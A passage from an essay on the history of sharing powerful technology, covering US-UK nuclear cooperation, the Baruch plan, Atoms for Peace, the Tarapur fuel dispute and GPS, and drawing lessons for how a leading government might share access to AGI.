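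Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the early nuclear years as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They pay more attention to how officials formed their beliefs than to the final failure. They also list ways AI differs from the nuclear case. States controlled early nuclear technology, while companies lead in AI. Extra warheads add little once a country can be sure of striking back, but there is no obvious point at which further gains in AI capability stop being useful. The diplomats of 1946 had also just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities.

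### The promise to Britain

Britain was the first country to start a concerted bomb program. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235. A British committee investigated, and its 1941 report helped persuade American officials that a bomb was practical. But Britain could not spare the resources to build the necessary plants in wartime, so it paused its own program, joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner and sent its experts to work there.

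Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on the terms at Quebec on August 19, 1943. According to the preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, so the United States was bearing far more of the expense. The agreement contained the promises about using the bomb, which Aschenbrenner later took as a model, and provided for a full exchange of scientific research. The two countries would share information about large plants only under special arrangements that a joint committee had to approve. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

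The Quebec Agreement was mainly about winning the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a short note on what would happen afterward. Full collaboration on military and commercial uses would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither government could end it alone.

Roosevelt died seven months later. American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the note, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement to cooperate secret from most policymakers, including Harry Truman, who ignored the agreement when he learned of it.

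### How the promise ended

In November 1945, Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers supporting "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how quickly they disagreed about what that phrase meant. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. American officials hesitated to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also said that the United Nations would have to register any revised agreement, which could upset the talks on international control.

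Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to information that would help it catch up. Truman replied that he had meant to share only basic science. He said nobody had told him that the memorandum covered the design of plants.

Congress then made the dispute largely irrelevant. On August 1, 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and it tightly restricted information about weapons. Britain's access now depended largely on whether negotiations with the Soviet Union succeeded.

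The members of Congress who wrote the act did not know about the Quebec or Hyde Park agreements. Roosevelt had never submitted either to the Senate. Leading members of the congressional atomic energy committee learned the terms in 1947, and the British government did not publish the Quebec text until 1954. When Churchill showed the text to Senator McMahon in 1952, McMahon told him that there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen the agreement.

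That was a friendly remark to a visiting prime minister, made long after the vote. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were appalled in 1947 to learn that the United States needed British consent to use its own bombs, and wanted the arrangement ended. If Congress had known about Roosevelt's promise in time, it might have kept it or repudiated it sooner. Espionage had also made sharing harder to defend. In early 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the wartime project there.

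### What Britain did next

Attlee and a few ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested its first device in October 1952. Congress could stop American officials from sending documents, but British scientists still remembered what they had learned. A country that had only used another government's AGI system through an account would have much less to start from.

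Britain also had some leverage through uranium. Under an interim arrangement from July 1946, the two countries divided new supplies of ore equally. Britain accumulated much more ore than it could use, while the American program ran short. In November 1947, after consulting the congressional committee, the administration decided to reopen negotiations, mainly to get more ore.

The resulting agreement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. The United States got most of the available uranium. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, though Arneson acknowledges that the Americans shared less than the British wanted. The United States had returned to negotiations because of the uranium, but Britain gained very little from it. Britain badly needed American economic aid at the time, which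 probably made it reluctant to hold out for more.

Full cooperation on weapons returned only in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the following month. Congress changed the law so that allies which had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons could receive design information. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a mutual defense agreement in July 1958. Britain had regained its access after 12 years, partly by showing that it could build the weapons without American help.

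### The offer to the Soviet Union

In January 1946, while Congress was still working on the act, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. One of the consultants was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

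In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations because they did not think inspectors could police rival national programs. The Authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own with which to respond. The group also hoped the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel to make it very hard to use in a bomb, but this did not work.

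The consultants' first draft barely covered the transition. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, describes how Acheson's committee made them add a section on it. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had a large army. Giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, wanted explicit stages so that Americans would know what position they would be in if someone double-crossed them. The consultants worried that a schedule would imply distrust of other countries, but they wrote one because otherwise someone else would have.

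Their transition would run roughly as follows:

1. The United States tells the other negotiators enough atomic theory for them to understand the plan.
2. Governments create the Authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
3. The Authority takes over the production plants and receives the knowledge needed to run them.
4. It takes over research on atomic explosives and learns how to make a bomb.

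Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. It assured American readers that the important plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the United States would be in a favorable position if the plan broke down.

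### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal, and he made their plan tougher and friendlier to business. Private companies could keep mining uranium. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

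Baruch presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had once an adequate control system was working and governments had agreed on punishments for violations. He did not explain how anyone would determine that the system was adequate.

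Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the opposite sequence. Governments would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of it taking effect. He also proposed two committees, according to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent home that evening. One would arrange exchanges of scientific information, including industrial methods, and the other would work on ways to prevent harmful use of atomic energy, including controls and sanctions.

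| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Disclosure of some theory, then control of raw materials | Much the same, with a survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| End of American bombs | At some later stage, with no date | After control and punishments are in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who decides that a stage is complete | Left to negotiation | The charter would set the method | No stages before disarmament |
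| Punishment of violators | Not covered | No veto | Under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

### Who would have to go first

If the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch plan and the plan had collapsed after the survey of raw materials, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, as well as a map of Soviet uranium deposits that could help it plan an attack. The Soviet Union would have learned some theory. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have quit at that point after giving up very little.

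Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know about their scientific progress or their uranium and thorium. The plan asked them to disclose both before Washington decided whether to continue.

Gromyko's plan would in turn have exposed the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone had agreed on how to detect a secret Soviet program. Soviet negotiators acknowledged that a control agreement might never follow. But the immediate loss might have been smaller than it seemed. Military planners assumed in January 1946 that they had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. The Soviets also agreed in later talks that nobody should destroy the nuclear fuel inside the weapons. Whoever kept the fuel and the factories could have made new bombs.

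The UN commission did not say who would judge the stages until December 1946, when it adopted a report giving itself the power to decide when each stage was complete. Ten of its 12 members supported the American plan. The Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and then rely on that majority to decide when the Americans should give up their bombs. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

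A better schedule might have made the steps more equal, but it could not have divided the bombs into very small installments. Trading in small installments works best when each side has many things of similar value to hand over. The American monopoly, which came last on the list, was worth far more than anything else on it.

### The veto and the vote

Baruch insisted most strongly on removing the veto. Under the UN Charter, the Soviet Union could block any punishment the Security Council proposed, including one aimed at itself. Giving up that power would have been a serious concession for a country that was usually outvoted in the United Nations. The Soviets could imagine the majority accusing them of a violation and using the accusation to justify an attack.

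Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the Security Council veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it despite a veto, and that removing the veto would not make that war any less dangerous. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

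The two sides were closer on the issue of inspections than their speeches suggested. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said in August that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. By November, Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The Soviets also accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But they still wanted inspections at fixed intervals, and most of the commission thought their proposals were too weak for inspectors to find a hidden plant.

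On December 30, 1946, the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called it a triumph for the American plan. But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended that November.

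### Why the offer failed

Wu cites the view that the timing of American disarmament was perhaps the most fundamental disagreement. The newspaper *Pravda* objected in its first detailed attack on the plan that the Americans could keep making bombs during most of the transition. A different sequence might still have failed, because both governments may have been unwilling to give up the bomb under any schedule.

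The evidence suggests that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He ordered a crash program to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show that Stalin followed the negotiations closely, but warns that this does not mean he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Stalin was therefore determined to build a bomb partly because he did not believe the American promise to give up theirs.

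He had some reason to doubt it. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of that year his administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They cite the historian Shane Maddock, who thinks Baruch designed the plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. That fits less well with the plan's origins, since Acheson's consultants seem to have believed that their plan could work, and Baruch kept much of it. American officials argued among themselves about the veto, but OSTI's *International Control*, a Department of Energy history, says that they never considered concessions on the transfer by stages.

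Many of them also thought they had plenty of time. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and Groves believed the Soviets lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Bush and the chemist James Conant had been nearly right when they warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. A government that overestimates its lead will see less reason to give it up in a deal.

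Espionage probably mattered less to the outcome than these beliefs did. It gave the Soviets technical information they might otherwise have hoped to get through an agreement, and it gave American opponents of sharing a strong argument. But historians disagree about how much it changed American policy toward Moscow, and Stalin would have had strong reasons to want a bomb even without the spying.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the effort fail. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status or two powers with equal forces. They acknowledge that their evidence is much better for the American side than for the Soviet one.

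Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), a repost of an essay by the historian James Chace, argues more hopefully that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed the approach that Stimson and Acheson favored in autumn 1945. Stimson had once seen the bomb as a "master card" in postwar diplomacy, but he changed his mind after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He proposed going to the Soviets directly, before the United States settled on a plan for them to accept or reject.

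Nobody tried Stimson's approach, so the failure of Baruch's plan doesn't prove that it would have failed too. But his proposal was vague. He suggested a covenant against military use without saying how anyone would enforce it, and some of the officials who discussed it thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Stalin had also already begun a crash program. In the summer of 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had asked Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project before the bomb was ready. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in the same Hyde Park note that promised Britain full collaboration after the war.

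## Atoms for Peace

Four years after the United Nations talks on atomic control collapsed, the United States made a much smaller offer. On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower told the General Assembly that countries with nuclear material should give some of it to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electric power. The program that followed, Atoms for Peace, supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The United States kept its weapons and built many more. Aschenbrenner later used the program as a model for his outer circle.

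Eisenhower had less of a lead to protect than Truman. He told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons had ended several years earlier and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually know how to build them. According to a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Canada and Britain were also becoming commercial competitors. Secrecy about reactors was therefore losing its value, and the United States could gain friends and customers by giving it up.

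### The uranium bank

Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments regularly contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to an international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" against seizure and lend the material to peaceful projects. The first contributions would be small, but as they grew, they would begin to reduce the stockpiles available for bombs.

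The pool avoided the problem of who should go first, which had defeated Baruch's plan. No country had to admit inspectors, because the agency could weigh what arrived. If the Soviets stopped contributing, the Americans could stop too, and they would have lost only a few kilograms of material.

Equal contributions would still have favored the side with more material. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days after the speech that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. In 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that power reactors would produce plutonium, so spreading them would also spread the means of making bombs.

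In *Looking back*, David Fischer, a former senior agency official, describes an ambitious original idea. Its main purpose was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of nuclear material until neither side had enough for a surprise knockout blow. A monitored freeze on making new material would follow later. When the agency opened in 1957, neither the reduction nor the freeze was likely soon.

The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The American pledge was enough for 200 bombs and the Soviet one for two, at the agency's later rough figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

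Even the 5,000 kilograms came out of 20,000 that Eisenhower had already set aside for peaceful use abroad. Most friendly countries could get the rest directly from Washington, so they had little reason to go through the IAEA. The agency was supposed to help shrink the arsenals by serving as a bank for fissile material, but it became a minor broker of reactor fuel.

### What Washington shared and what it kept

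Congress had to change the law first, because the McMahon Act still blocked most cooperation. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the government to sign cooperation agreements with other countries. A partner had to promise not to use American material or equipment for weapons, and not to transfer either without permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), exports of reactors, their critical parts and fuel still require such an agreement, and the law lists grounds for ending cooperation.

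By about 1956 the United States had 32 agreements on research and seven on power, with a dozen more under discussion or negotiation. The number of partners then leveled off while the trade grew. At the end of 1974, agreements were in effect with 29 countries, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European atomic energy community, Euratom, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. By then, American exports under the program had reached billions of dollars.

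A typical early partner got a research reactor, which doesn't generate electricity but provides neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. From June 1955 the United States offered to pay half the cost, up to $350,000, and its first commitments were to Brazil, Spain, the Netherlands and Denmark. Foreign scientists trained at a new school at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, American scientists published papers they had kept secret, including some on how to separate plutonium from used fuel.

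The fuel came with tighter conditions. Natural uranium is less than 1 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The early research agreements let a partner lease up to six kilograms of uranium-235 in fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent, well below what a practical bomb needs. Power agreements with Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands allowed 500 kilograms over ten years, including six kilograms that could be enriched to 90 percent for testing materials. Belgium was allowed eight kilograms at that level, apparently because of its preferred status. Partners had to send used fuel to the United States, or to a plant it approved, for reprocessing, which chemically extracts plutonium.

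The United States did not share weapon designs or the technology for enriching uranium. Partners kept the reactors and training they received, but they could still depend on the United States to keep agreeing to supply fuel.

### The agency's founding bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under its statute, it would help members use atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and members that took its help would let inspectors check that it was not put to military use. These checks, called safeguards, applied only to projects that the agency supported or that governments asked it to watch, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to open their weapons plants to inspectors.

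Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic program, objected during the negotiations that inspectors would visit only the countries that needed help, while the countries already making bombs would go on making them. He was right about the asymmetry, but Congress would probably not have allowed much help without some check against diverting it to weapons.

Recipient countries had votes in the IAEA, whose board reserved seats for the countries most advanced in atomic technology. Those votes gave them a say over the agency's budget and safeguards, but not over what the United States built. In the terms used for an AGI project, the United States shared access through an international body but did not internationalize its own nuclear program.

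The United States also funded the International Atomic Energy Agency while bypassing it. State Department records from the end of the 1950s show that the United States financed half the agency's operating budget. The same records include a concern that bilateral agreements were undercutting the agency, and a defense of those agreements as effective and older than the agency. The largest project of the period went to Euratom, which asked for American help to install a million kilowatts of nuclear power by 1963.

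The IAEA was more useful where a direct deal with the United States was awkward. American help first reached neutral Finland and communist Yugoslavia in 1960. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a report to Eisenhower's National Security Council, attributes this to an agreement between the United States and the IAEA.

### From CIRUS to the Indian test

India arranged to get its most important reactor before the agency existed. Canada agreed in 1956 to build a large research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. A reactor that uses heavy water to slow neutrons can run on natural uranium, so India would not need enriched fuel from anyone. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in 1960. India promised both suppliers that it would use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained a right to inspect.

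India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and opened it in 1964. Its engineers used chemistry that the Americans had published, and an American company helped with the design. More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American facilities over the life of the program.

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description was more plausible then than it is now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. But Washington had told India in 1970 that it would regard any explosion using plutonium made with American heavy water as a breach, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning in 1971. Canada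 suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the test and ended it in 1976.

India got a reactor, heavy water, published chemistry and training, each with a believable civilian use, and completed the last steps to a bomb itself. The test came 14 years after the reactor first operated, and during that time the suppliers had only India's promise to rely on.

### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

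India might be an exception, so researchers have looked for a pattern across many countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

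Suppliers do not choose their partners at random, which makes the effect of their help harder to measure. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, also from 2009, Fuhrmann argues that they tend to help allies, the enemies of their enemies and fellow democracies. A country with a dangerous neighbor may therefore receive nuclear help and also want the bomb because of that neighbor. Statistical controls can account for some of this overlap, but probably not all.

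Nicholas Miller tested a narrower claim in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He counted power reactors in operation or under construction, but not research reactors. He found that 28 countries with such programs never pursued a bomb between 1945 and 2009. Seventeen countries did pursue one from 1954 on, but only five of them had started an energy program first. Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running at the time, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

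| Miller's comparison | No energy program | Energy program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons efforts that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons effort | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of pursuing a bomb in which the country faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The 0.51 percent in the top row represents only about four weapons programs in 780 yearly observations, so it offers only weak support for Fuhrmann. After Miller accounted for wealth and industry, countries with energy programs had 40 percent higher odds of seeking a bomb, a difference that could easily be chance. An industrial base raised the odds sevenfold. Miller acknowledges that weapons programs are too rare for a powerful test, so the data cannot rule out a moderate effect from energy programs.

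His political explanation is that a power program gives foreign intelligence agencies more to watch and gives suppliers something they can cut off. Sweden started its program in the 1940s partly to make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, its reactors relied on American heavy water, and using cheap enriched fuel from the United States, which came with inspections, made more economic sense than pursuing the Swedish design. Diverting plutonium to weapons would have put the energy program at risk. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting wanted to accept American demands about its nuclear work because they expected reactors to provide half the island's electricity, using fuel that the United States controlled.

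Both countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Taiwan, for example, depended on the United States for its defense. Miller treats both as easy cases for his theory. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programs. The United States never sanctioned France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other foreign-policy goals became more important.

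The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest, since India's plutonium came from a kind of reactor that Miller excludes. Training and small reactors can give a country skills that suppliers can't take back, while a large power program makes it dependent on deliveries. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) argues that even the training might backfire on a state seeking weapons, because in Tito's Yugoslavia foreign contacts made it easier for discontented scientists to leave.

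Sweden is the hopeful precedent for a leader trying to stop rival AGI projects. Good access made an independent program look like a waste of money to the Swedes, as long as they believed the fuel would keep coming.

### The dispute over Tarapur

India tested that belief more than any other customer. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and all their enriched fuel for 30 years. India agreed to use that fuel and to accept inspections at the plant. General Electric built the reactors, which began producing electricity in 1969.

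American supplies became less certain in the 1970s. In 1974 the government stopped taking new orders for enrichment because its plants were fully booked. Congress also wanted stricter rules after the Indian test. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978, gave countries without recognized nuclear arsenals two years to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, including those they had built themselves, or lose American exports.

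India refused. Tarapur already had inspectors, but CIRUS and the reprocessing plant did not, and opening them would have ended the weapons option that India had just demonstrated. Carter still wanted to send the fuel, partly to keep good relations with New Delhi. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against two export licenses, and Carter overruled it. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46, which allowed it to go ahead.

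In 1982 President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead of the United States, with inspections continuing at Tarapur. The agreement let the American government stop deliveries without leaving the reactors idle.

India saw this as a broken promise. It had signed a contract for 30 years of fuel and kept its terms at Tarapur, where nobody had found a diversion. Fifteen years after the signing, Congress added a condition that covered every other nuclear site in the country. India could not easily buy fuel elsewhere without releasing the United States from its obligation, and Washington would not let it reprocess the used fuel piling up at the plant.

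Many in Congress saw the cutoff as overdue enforcement. India had promised to use American heavy water peacefully, had ignored a written warning about explosions, and now wanted more nuclear supplies from the United States. Continuing to deliver them would have shown every other customer that it could ignore American conditions and still be supplied.

India had the better argument about Tarapur, but the United States was on firmer ground about CIRUS. The problem was that Congress used the Tarapur agreement to punish India's conduct under the CIRUS agreement, and neither agreement had terms on whether it could. Enforcement would also have been more convincing if it had been prompt. The United States kept shipping fuel for years after the explosion, and Carter was still fighting for deliveries six years later. Other governments could have concluded from the episode either that the United States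 kept its word or that it did not.

The 1978 act led to a cutoff for India, but close allies in Europe received repeated waivers. The act also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements, including the one with Euratom, which resisted giving the United States a veto over reprocessing. American presidents extended cooperation with Euratom one year at a time until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

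The United States eventually made an exception to the rule for India, because geopolitics had changed and Washington now wanted India as a partner. When President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear cooperation in 2005, American law still barred such trade because India did not allow safeguards on all its facilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Congress exempted India, and the two countries signed an agreement in 2008 while India kept its weapons.

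### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A government offering access to AGI would face much the same choices about whom to favor, what to withhold and when to cut a partner off. It would also need to specify in advance which conduct, in which programs, could lead it to end a partner's access. The Tarapur agreement did not do this for India's other reactors, and an AGI agreement could similarly fail to cover a partner that used the shared system for hospitals while training a separate model for its army.

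The line between civilian and military use is much thinner for AI than for nuclear technology, however. Making weapons from a civilian reactor takes a reprocessing plant, a bomb design and usually years of work, and every stage leaves something for inspectors or spies to find. A general AI model that helps engineers find flaws in a power company's software could help soldiers attack another country's grid the same day, without anyone building a new plant. Inspectors can measure a fifth of a bomb's worth of plutonium, but they have no equivalent way to measure how much military help a ministry got from its questions to a model.

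Giving partners access through accounts lets the leader record what they ask, so in this respect it would know more than Canada, which could not see inside CIRUS without India's permission. But few governments would want Washington to read their ministries' questions, and a partner that held the weights could run the model unobserved. Partners might also use a model's answers to train one of their own, much as India used CIRUS to make plutonium.

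Suppliers could also cut off AI faster than nuclear fuel. A power reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and a customer can store more, so India had time during the Tarapur dispute to argue, wait for votes in Congress and arrange deliveries from France. A country that lost its account with an AGI project would have no such reserve. India also kept its own nuclear program, but countries in Aschenbrenner's outer circle could not have their own AGI programs.

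## GPS: free access without shared control

The United States opened the Global Positioning System (GPS) on much simpler terms than its nuclear help, which came with conditions and could be ended one partner at a time. Anyone with a receiver can use the signal for free, and no foreign government has to sign anything. The American military still runs the satellites, and no other country has a vote. The United States has largely kept its promises about GPS since 1983, and in some ways improved on them, but Russia, China, the European Union and India all run their own systems.

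### The signal and its deliberate errors

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would fix its location, but the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so it needs a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error. If a satellite's clock is off by even a third of a millionth of a second, the calculated distance is off by 100 meters.

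The Pentagon exploited this with a feature called Selective Availability. From March 25, 1990, the satellites broadcast slightly false clock signals and orbital data, and only authorized receivers could remove the errors. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, civilian positions were off by about 100 meters as a result. The effect varied with the equipment. At a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95 percent of readings fell within a radius of 45 meters on the last full day of Selective Availability and within 6.3 meters two days later (*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*).

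### From Reagan's offer to satellites without the feature

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered GPS to civilian aircraft as soon as it was operational, which it expected in 1988. The system was not complete until 1995. The designers of GPS had already included an open signal alongside the encrypted one, although President Reagan often gets credit for turning a military system into a civilian one. Reagan publicly promised that the open signal would be available, but he did not promise any particular accuracy, so the Pentagon could start degrading it in 1990 without breaking his promise.

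Degrading the civilian signal soon caused problems for the United States itself. The army did not have enough military receivers for the Gulf War, and many soldiers carried civilian ones, so the Pentagon switched Selective Availability off from September 1990 until July 1991. Civilian agencies also learned to correct the errors, which meant the government was paying to undo its own policy. A ground station at a known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction, which improved accuracy to between one and seven meters. The Coast Guard ran a network of these stations.

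A clause in Congress's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* then required the Pentagon either to stop degrading the GPS signal after May 1, 1996, or to submit a plan, with dates, for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians. In March 1996, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* promised free worldwide service and announced an intention to end the degradation, known as Selective Availability, "within a decade". From 2000, the president would have to decide every year whether to continue Selective Availability. Congress wrote free service into law in 1997.

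President Clinton ended the degradation of the civilian signal at the first annual review, on the night of May 1, 2000, six years before the deadline. He could still have reversed the decision, because his order told the Pentagon not to give up its ability to resume the degradation.

In September 2007 his successor, George W. Bush, made that harder by deciding to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without Selective Availability. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) described the decision as removing "a source of uncertainty" for civilian users. It was a commitment device, since no later president can switch on a feature that a satellite doesn't have. But it took effect slowly, because the first GPS III satellite didn't launch until 2018 and older ones stayed in service alongside it.

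The same month, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration told the UN's aviation agency that the United States expected to give at least six years' notice before ending GPS service. Her letter, reproduced in the US State Department's *Icao Acknowledges U.S. Offer Continuing Gps Services* (2008), described the US assurances as "political commitments" offered "in lieu of an agreement" and made them subject to funding from Congress.

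### Why Washington kept its word

The Pentagon gave up Selective Availability after it had a more precise way to deny access to GPS. In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the joint staff to plan the change. The staff reported 14 months later, in February 2000, just after a final test had convinced officials that they could block GPS in one region and leave it working elsewhere. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Money said that the timing had depended on this ability. American forces could jam the signal in the Balkans, for example, without affecting anyone in Frankfurt. Ending Selective Availability then took little more than a software change.

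Commercial users pushed in the same direction. By 2000 people were using more than four million receivers, and the US government expected the market, which American companies led, to double from $8 billion that year to $16 billion in 2003. Running and modernizing the system cost about $500 million a year regardless of how many people used it, so a new user in Brazil cost the government nothing and might well buy an American receiver.

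Officials gave different accounts of how much foreign competition mattered. Clinton's national security and science advisers told him in a secret memo on April 28, 2000, that ending Selective Availability might influence Europeans who were considering their own system, Galileo. "We hope to discourage Galileo's development," they wrote in the memo, which the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) has since released. Three days later James Baker, who ran the government's ocean and weather agency, told reporters that foreign systems were "not really a driver". Money also denied any link to a radio conference that opened the following week, where governments approved more frequencies for satellite navigation, including Galileo.

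The secret memo is better evidence of private motives than a press briefing. But its main argument was that the degradation had "minimal military utility" and that ending it would bring large economic benefits. In 1996, well before Europe committed to Galileo, Clinton had already set the deadline for ending it. Competition was probably an extra reason to do what the government already wanted to do.

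Promises about GPS are also unusually easy to keep because everyone receives the same broadcast signal. Selective Availability made navigation worse for American drivers and allied airlines along with everyone else, so a president who restored it would have angered his own voters. An AGI project that gave partners access through accounts could close one country's accounts without inconveniencing anyone at home.

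### Europe builds Galileo

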